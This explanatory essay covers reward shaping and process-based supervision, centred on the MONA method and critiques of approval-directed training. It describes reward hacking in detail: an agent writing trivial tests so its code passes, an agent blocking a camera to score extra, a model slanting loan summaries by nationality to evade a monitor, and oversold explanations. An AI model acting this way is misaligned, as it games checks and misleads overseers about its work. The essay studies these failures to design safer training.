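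R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so for the next model, R1, DeepSeek collected thousands of examples written in a conversational, human style and trained the model on them before reinforcement learning. It also added a reward for keeping to one language. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes that R1 reportedly matched OpenAI's o1 on many reasoning and mathematics tests, so the examples didn't obviously limit R1's performance.

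Users also want readable reasoning, which a check of the final answer doesn't measure. In that respect, the human examples specified the objective more fully than the check did, whatever their effect on exploration.

### Can evaluators learn better strategies?

Evaluators' standards can change if they can learn from the agent. The best evidence comes from chess. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that had mastered chess by playing itself. The concepts appeared to go beyond existing human knowledge. The researchers taught them to four top grandmasters using positions that illustrated each concept, and all four got better at solving such positions.

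This shows that people can learn some strategies they haven't discovered themselves. Only four players took part, though, and solving selected positions is easier than recognising an unfamiliar idea during a game. More importantly, AlphaZero had found these concepts before anyone taught them to the grandmasters. If grandmasters had approved or rejected its moves during training, it might never have found them.

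### Guidance that ends

The harm depends partly on whether the teacher's strategy stays in the reward. Knox and colleagues discuss a car whose penalty for crashing is so large that it learns not to move. They suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. The small penalty lets the car practise, and once the penalty reaches its true value, the best policy is the one that the true reward favours. A bonus for staying in the centre of the lane stays in the reward unless the designer removes it.

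AlphaGo's use of human games was temporary in this sense. Its network first learned from human moves, but its later training rewarded winning, and it could still find move 37. In the 2018 Atari experiments, phasing out the demonstrations likewise helped in Enduro, where the agent could outplay the expert, but not in games where the agent still needed them.

Temporary guidance can have lasting effects. Removing it makes the original best policy optimal again, but a learner that began with human habits may never explore far enough to find that policy. AlphaGo Master's loss to AlphaGo Zero is consistent with this, though other differences between the two programs could also explain the loss. Some designers would accept this limit to keep an agent to strategies that people understand and approve of.

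## Approving each step instead of rewarding results

Some AI safety researchers propose rewarding each step an agent takes based on whether an overseer, judging before anyone knows how it turns out, thinks it is a good idea. This judgment replaces the outcome as the training signal. The researchers would accept an agent that never finds a surprising, strong move like AlphaGo's move 37 in order to keep it from learning plans that people don't understand.

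Approving each step reverses the usual aim of shaping, which is to raise a score the designers trust. In Enduro, for example, credit for progress was useful because it led to a higher game score. Here the designers doubt the measure of success itself. Suppose an agent runs a shop and earns reward for the profit shown in its accounts. It can raise that figure by selling more or by falsifying the accounts, and if it falsifies them well enough, nobody will correct the reward. An agent whose overseer approves only steps that make sense for a shopkeeper may well record a lower profit, and the designers intend this departure from the measured result.

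### From approved actions to approved processes

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on Atari games, proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. An approval-directed agent picks the action that its human operator would rate most highly after thinking it over. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* contrasts such agents with ones that maximise a utility function, which measures how good an outcome is.

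In one of Christiano's examples, an agent called Arthur plays chess by choosing moves that its overseer, Hugh, would consider good, even if better moves exist. A move has to look good to both of them, so the weaker of the two limits Arthur's play. But Christiano expected mistakes to do less damage. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur acts carelessly, but Hugh can notice and correct this. An agent with a slightly wrong goal might instead work against its owner and hide the problem.

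Hugh's ratings have to reflect how much better one action is than another. Suppose Arthur thinks that a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh would instead give a safe but slightly longer route 0.995 whether or not the bridge will collapse, Arthur takes that route.

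In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Stuhlmüller and Byun of the research organisation Ought applied similar reasoning to whole systems. A business adviser trained on outcomes learns to make decisions that look good in hindsight, while one trained on process learns to make decisions that look good in advance to a supervisor who has examined them carefully. Stuhlmüller and Byun point out that engineers had no record of similar telescopes to learn from, but expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it.

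Stuhlmüller and Byun give two reasons to train on a system's steps rather than its outcomes. For some tasks, such as forecasting the effects of a policy over decades, outcomes arrive too late to train on. And an agent has no reason to game an outcome measure that plays no part in its training. These are arguments rather than experimental results, and Stuhlmüller and Byun still expect strong pressure to train on outcomes, because training a whole system on one measure can almost always improve performance on that measure.

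Step labels can reduce reasoning errors in mathematics, but they don't by themselves remove an agent's incentive to take early steps that make later rewards easier to get. That incentive remains if training adds up the rewards for all the steps. A designer therefore has to decide separately whether overseers see outcomes and whether later rewards count towards earlier steps.

### Removing the reward for long plans

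*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses both choices. In MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, the agent learns from one step at a time while the overseer thinks about the future.

At each step, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest expected value of

r(s₁, a₁) + γr(s₂, a₂) + γ²r(s₃, a₃) + …

MONA favours the action with the highest value of

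r(s₁, a₁) + approval(s₁, a₁),

where approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. No later reward appears in the second expression.

TAMER agents also ignored later feedback, because Knox and Stone thought trainers had already taken the future into account when giving feedback. Farquhar and colleagues cite this earlier work and describe approval as a kind of reward shaping, but their reason for ignoring later rewards is that an agent shouldn't benefit from a plan the overseer didn't foresee.

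Ignoring later rewards doesn't have to make an agent worse. If approval equals V*, the optimal value of the next state, the agent behaves optimally by choosing the best immediate total, as it did in the corridor with potential-based shaping. If approval equals the value of the next state under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert. It picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards, which can't be worse than the expert's own choice.

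But both results measure success by the reward r. If r has a flaw, an overseer who perfectly predicts future r will approve the steps needed to exploit that flaw. The overseer has to judge whether a step leads to what people want, which may differ from what r rewards.

### Easy tests and trivial code

Farquhar and colleagues distinguish reward hacking in a single step from hacking that needs several steps, none of which would be enough alone. In the first step of their main example, an agent reads a programming problem and writes ten tests for it. In the second, it writes code and earns reward for passing those tests. A language model scores the tests for validity and correctness but ignores whether they cover the whole problem.

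The test score has a tenth of the weight of the code score. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both get full marks, and the agent's code passes 60% of the thorough tests and all the trivial ones.

| Tests the agent writes | Reward for the tests | Reward for the code | Credit for writing these tests, ordinary training | Credit for writing these tests, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
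| Trivial | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training reinforces trivial tests because they make the second reward easier to get. Under MONA, trivial and thorough tests earn the same credit, so training favours neither. The agent probably keeps writing reasonable tests out of habit, and training would reinforce them if the overseer also valued coverage.

The researchers trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on 649 Python problems, running each method ten times. The model was already good at such problems, so they prompted it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement.

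After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, the MONA agent's code sorted the list, but the ordinary agent's only test used a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. This passed every test and took eight fewer characters than sorting, which was worth 0.016 points because the reward included a small penalty for long code. Later in training, the ordinary agent's code returned a constant.

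Ordinary training scored higher on the training reward, but MONA did better on separate, high-quality tests used as the ground truth. MONA agents also tried easy tests during training but didn't settle on them. Both methods used the same rewards, so this is good evidence that letting the code reward count towards the tests caused the hacking. It is weaker evidence that MONA is necessary, because anyone who looked at ten identical tests could have spotted the problem and changed the reward.

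### Blocking the camera

The second experiment is a puzzle on a four-by-four grid, in which an agent is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent earns 1 point per box and loses 0.01 per step, so it can score higher by blocking the camera with one box, pushing the other into the hole, and then pushing in the box that blocked the camera. If this takes 20 steps, it earns 1.8, compared with 0.9 for the intended solution in 10 steps. Under the true objective, the second box loses a point instead of earning one, so the same 20 steps earn −0.2.

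Farquhar and colleagues calculated approval from a policy that solved the puzzle as intended, then added random noise to imitate less reliable overseers. They also varied the horizon, the number of steps over which the agent maximises reward.

With accurate approval, agents with a one-step horizon learned the intended solution, while agents with long horizons learned to block the camera. With noisier approval, agents needed longer horizons to solve the puzzle consistently. Even with a lot of noise, agents with the right horizon performed well without hacking. Agents with no approval also needed a longer horizon to solve the puzzle, but they hacked less than agents with very noisy approval. So in this puzzle, approval mainly made the agent competent, and the short horizon kept it from hacking.

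The longest safe planning horizon depends on the hack. When blocking the camera took more boxes, agents could plan further ahead without learning to block it. A designer who doesn't know what hacks are possible can't calculate this limit in advance.

MONA also taught the intended solution to an agent that had already learned the hack and blocked the camera every time. This took about as many training steps as training an agent from scratch, so MONA does more than steer exploration away from the hack.

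The overseer in these experiments had effectively solved the puzzle already. Heath (2026) tried replacing it with a learned overseer in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. The first two rows below come from results that Farquhar and colleagues released, and the third comes from Heath's small pilot runs.

| Training | Intended solution | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 7.7% | 91.5% |
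| MONA with ideal approval | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| MONA with Heath's best learned overseer | 11.9% | 0.0% |

The learned overseer's zero hacking rate is not very reassuring, because an agent that rarely manages to push in one box is unlikely to manage two. Heath attributes the poor performance to too little training, which is plausible because this run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. The overseer also learned partly from examples labelled as hacking, so somebody had to recognise the hack first, which MONA is supposed to make unnecessary.

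No person approved a step in any of these experiments. They show how approval with certain properties affects an agent's incentives, but not whether human overseers would give that kind of approval.

### When approval follows results

The protection weakens if overseers base their approval on outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues showed this with a language model that first summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The model was supposed to ignore the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it in the summary. But the researchers built the data so that deciding by nationality always produced the rewarded answer, while deciding by cash flow produced it only 70% of the time.

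A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA agents scored about that, while ordinary agents scored higher by making the tone of the summary depend on nationality, which the monitor didn't catch. More generally, rewarding a model's written reasoning for looking acceptable can make that reasoning less informative.

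The researchers then changed how MONA's approval worked. A frozen copy of the model read each summary and made a decision, and the summary earned approval if the decision was correct. The agent again learned to slant its summaries, because the frozen copy responded to their tone. The agent was still learning from one step at a time, but the approval for that step now depended on the outcome.

By this standard, many of the step rewards used to train reasoning models would not count as approval. Setlur and colleagues, for example, scored a step by how often a second model went on to reach the right answer. In their post about MONA, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah explicitly rule out step rewards calculated from results.

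Outcomes can also influence an overseer's approval even if the overseer never carries out the proposed action. Farquhar and colleagues consider asking a prediction market how well each loan summary will do. Traders might notice that a certain tone tends to come before high rewards and bet accordingly, without telling anyone why. A human overseer who sees many results could similarly start to approve whatever has worked before. This is hard to avoid, because people also learn to recognise good strategies by seeing results.

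*MONA* orders the options for approving steps by how much they depend on outcomes. In the safest option, the overseer approves a step only if it would help them finish the task themselves. In the second, which is less restrictive, the overseer predicts how useful the step will be to the agent, so they must understand the plan but need not be able to carry it out. With more dependence on outcomes, the overseer consults a stronger predictor, such as a market, or tries the plan in a simulator. With the most, the overseer observes what happens and rewards steps accordingly, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers expect the second option to be right in many cases.

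Farquhar and colleagues contrast MONA with a 2025 proposal by Liang and colleagues that deliberately ties feedback more closely to outcomes. Evaluators see simulated consequences of a chatbot's response before they judge it. The proposal aims to stop chatbots from telling people what they want to hear, which is a hack within a single step. Approval based on foresight doesn't address that problem, but judging responses in hindsight can bring back hacks that take several steps.

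### What overseers can't judge

The most detailed criticism, Byrnes's *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* (2023), predates *MONA*. It examines a version of the idea from Holden Karnofsky, whose *Success without dignity* contrasts judging long episodes by their results with approving each local step. Rohin Shah, the senior author of *MONA*, has since confirmed that Byrnes was describing the same idea.

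Byrnes agrees that approving each step solves one narrow problem. Without it, an AI system might do something slightly manipulative, get a better result, and earn reward for it because nobody noticed. Over many repetitions, it would learn to manipulate people more boldly and skilfully. This can't happen if the reward comes only from judging proposed steps before anyone carries them out.

But Byrnes thinks such a system could lose so much ability that it couldn't do anything significant. Suppose it is designing an aeroplane and proposes to email a bolt supplier about the temperature at which the factory tempers its steel. The question might be vital or pointless, and an overseer who hasn't followed the whole project can't tell. Because the system aims only for a high rating, not a good aeroplane, the overseer's rating has to single out this email from perhaps a thousand similar ones that wouldn't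 help. Seeing that the email is reasonable isn't enough to do that.

Overseers also struggle to judge steps that gather information, because they can't see what the system already knows. For example, a system might propose buying a $225 laser safety standard to settle a question about the rules. The purchase is worthwhile only if the system doesn't already know the answer. Training therefore favours requests that would resolve the uncertainty the overseer thinks the system has, which may be quite different from its real uncertainty.

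Farquhar and colleagues reply in part that judging a plan is easier than making one. Their overseers could spend thousands of hours researching a single step, or ask the agent to explain it. They accept that a move like move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn this way. In the discussion below the post, Shah adds that many bad approvals are easy to recover from. If an overseer wrongly approves clicking on "Menu" while an agent is booking a restaurant table, the overseer can approve going back at the next step, so the agent would be a little inefficient but still useful.

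That answer works for mistakes that show up immediately. In the aeroplane example, the overseer might never recognise a useless email as a mistake, and would keep approving more of them. The two-step language tasks and the sixteen-square puzzle cannot show how often this would happen in a long project.

Explanations may help overseers understand a step, but they also give the agent a way to oversell it. Byrnes expects explanations to become gradually more manipulative, and even false where the overseer can't check them. Karnofsky responds that making a proposal look better than it is won't lead an AI system to escape human control, and Byrnes tentatively agrees. But overselling can still make the system bad at its job. In 2017, for example, evaluators approved of a robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object.

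Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA does not prevent hacks within a single step. In the programming task, for instance, an agent could write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. They argue that such hacks are usually easier to detect, if designers keep steps small enough to evaluate and too small to do unacceptable damage. For a very capable system, those steps might have to be very short. Karnofsky's version allows much longer steps. A system could think for five hours in ways nobody can follow before proposing an email, as long as it had no contact with the outside world during that time.

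Byrnes worries that during those hours, a system learning to predict an overseer's ratings would have to think about what the overseer expects to happen, and could come to care about the future itself. It might then pursue a long plan even though training would no longer reward one. Byrnes assumes that future systems will learn mainly by reinforcement and planning, and warns that the argument may not apply to language models. Farquhar and colleagues also say that MONA removes an incentive without guaranteeing how an agent will behave. A plan that ends badly could happen to look best to the overseer at every step.

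In 2025, MONA's developers advised against using it on the systems of the time, because people could still usually detect and correct those systems' reward hacking. They made an exception for cases where even rare, disguised failures would be intolerable and nobody would trust the monitor to catch them all.
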